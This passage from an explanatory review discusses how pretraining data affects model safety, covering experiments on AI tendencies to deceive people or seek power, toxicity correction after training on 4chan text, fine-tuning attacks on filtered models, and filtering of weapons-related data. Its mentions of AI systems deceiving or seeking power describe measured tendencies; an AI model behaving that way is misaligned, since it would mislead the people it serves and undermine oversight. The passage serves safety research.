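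This persistence is weaker evidence of entrenchment than it seems. Tice and colleagues note that their post-training data was mostly about people misusing a model, while the questions were about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. The old tendencies may have survived because post-training hardly addressed them.

The timing results are also evidence against a special role for early learning. Adding 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end of pretraining led to 15.2 percent bad choices after post-training, while adding about ten times as many throughout pretraining led to 13.2 percent. Before post-training, the late examples had the larger effect. They also lowered the average score on seven general-ability benchmarks less, from 0.49 to 0.47, compared with 0.45 for examples added throughout. Because each version had only one pretraining run, differences of a few points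 may be due to chance.

After post-training, the model pretrained with extra stories of bad behaviour made fewer bad choices than the model pretrained on normal text. This is the opposite of what we would expect if frequent patterns were always harder to change.

### When harmful text makes a model easier to correct

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, found something similar with toxic language. They pretrained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text and added varying amounts from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive posts. With 10 percent forum text, the toxicity of the model's writing before any correction rose from 41 to 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. After correction, the order reversed:

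| Share of forum text | Toxicity after supervised training | Toxicity after preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.3 | 38.9 |
| 5% | 38.4 | 33.9 |
| 10% | 37.6 | 27.5 |
| 15% | 37.5 | 26.9 |
| 20% | 38.2 | 29.3 |

The benefit was tiny with supervised training but substantial with preference training. It was also large when the researchers left the weights unchanged and steered the model's activations away from toxicity as it generated text.

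Their explanation is based on how much the direction for toxicity in a model's activity overlaps with the directions for other concepts. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart and 0 if they are at right angles. In a toy network, Li and colleagues found that a rare pattern overlapped heavily with others, and that more examples of it reduced the overlap. If the direction for toxicity overlaps little with others, training can reduce toxicity with less damage to everything else. This fits the earlier finding that very common associations are easy to redirect by editing a network's activity.

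This result may not contradict the finding that common facts are harder to unlearn, because the two experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues measured what the models wrote, but not how quickly the toxicity would return with more training. A clear internal signal could make a pattern easier to suppress without making it easier to remove.

The same idea may explain why models that read only safe text did badly in the experiments on safety lessons. A model may need to recognise harm to refuse it. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this applies to dispositions, such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, but not to precise technical knowledge. A model can put together an insult from ordinary words, while a laboratory method appears in only a few documents. In support, they found that one of the filtered models from Maini and colleagues didn't consistently resist fine-tuning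 attacks better than unfiltered ones.

The division isn't perfect, since removing text about AI did reduce bad choices in Tice and colleagues' experiment. Selecting only the safest text also removes a lot of useful material, so the poor results may come partly from narrower training data and not just from the lack of harmful examples.

### Filtering for larger models

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has tested a filter for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its best classifier was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining corpus, so it used a smaller one with an F1 score of 0.94. This score combines precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful) with recall (the share of harmful documents that the filter flags):

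F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A filter with precision and recall of 0.94 misses 6 percent of harmful documents. By the rough formula for BLOOM's accuracy on factual questions, cutting the documents to 6 percent of their original number would lower accuracy by only about 12 points.

Larger models also learn more from the text that remains after filtering. In the formula that Smith and colleagues fitted to scholarly references, a model about 2.4 times as large would make up for a 94 percent cut in the literature on a topic. Neither formula comes from an experiment on filtering, so these figures only illustrate the problem. A stricter filter, like the one in *Deep Ignorance*, can miss less, but it also removes more harmless text.

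The experiments on changing pretraining all used models with at most 6.9 billion weights and at most 600 billion training tokens, about a tenth of the number used to train Olmo 3. A larger model might work out a missing fact from the science left in its training data, but it might also learn safety lessons from fewer examples, so it isn't obvious whether changes to pretraining become more or less effective as models get larger.

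Developers can also restrict dangerous knowledge without removing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Because both are the same model, this difference can't come from filtering the pretraining data. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* says that Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, acquired its language abilities in pretraining and then went through substantial post-training intended to align its behaviour with the company's stated values.
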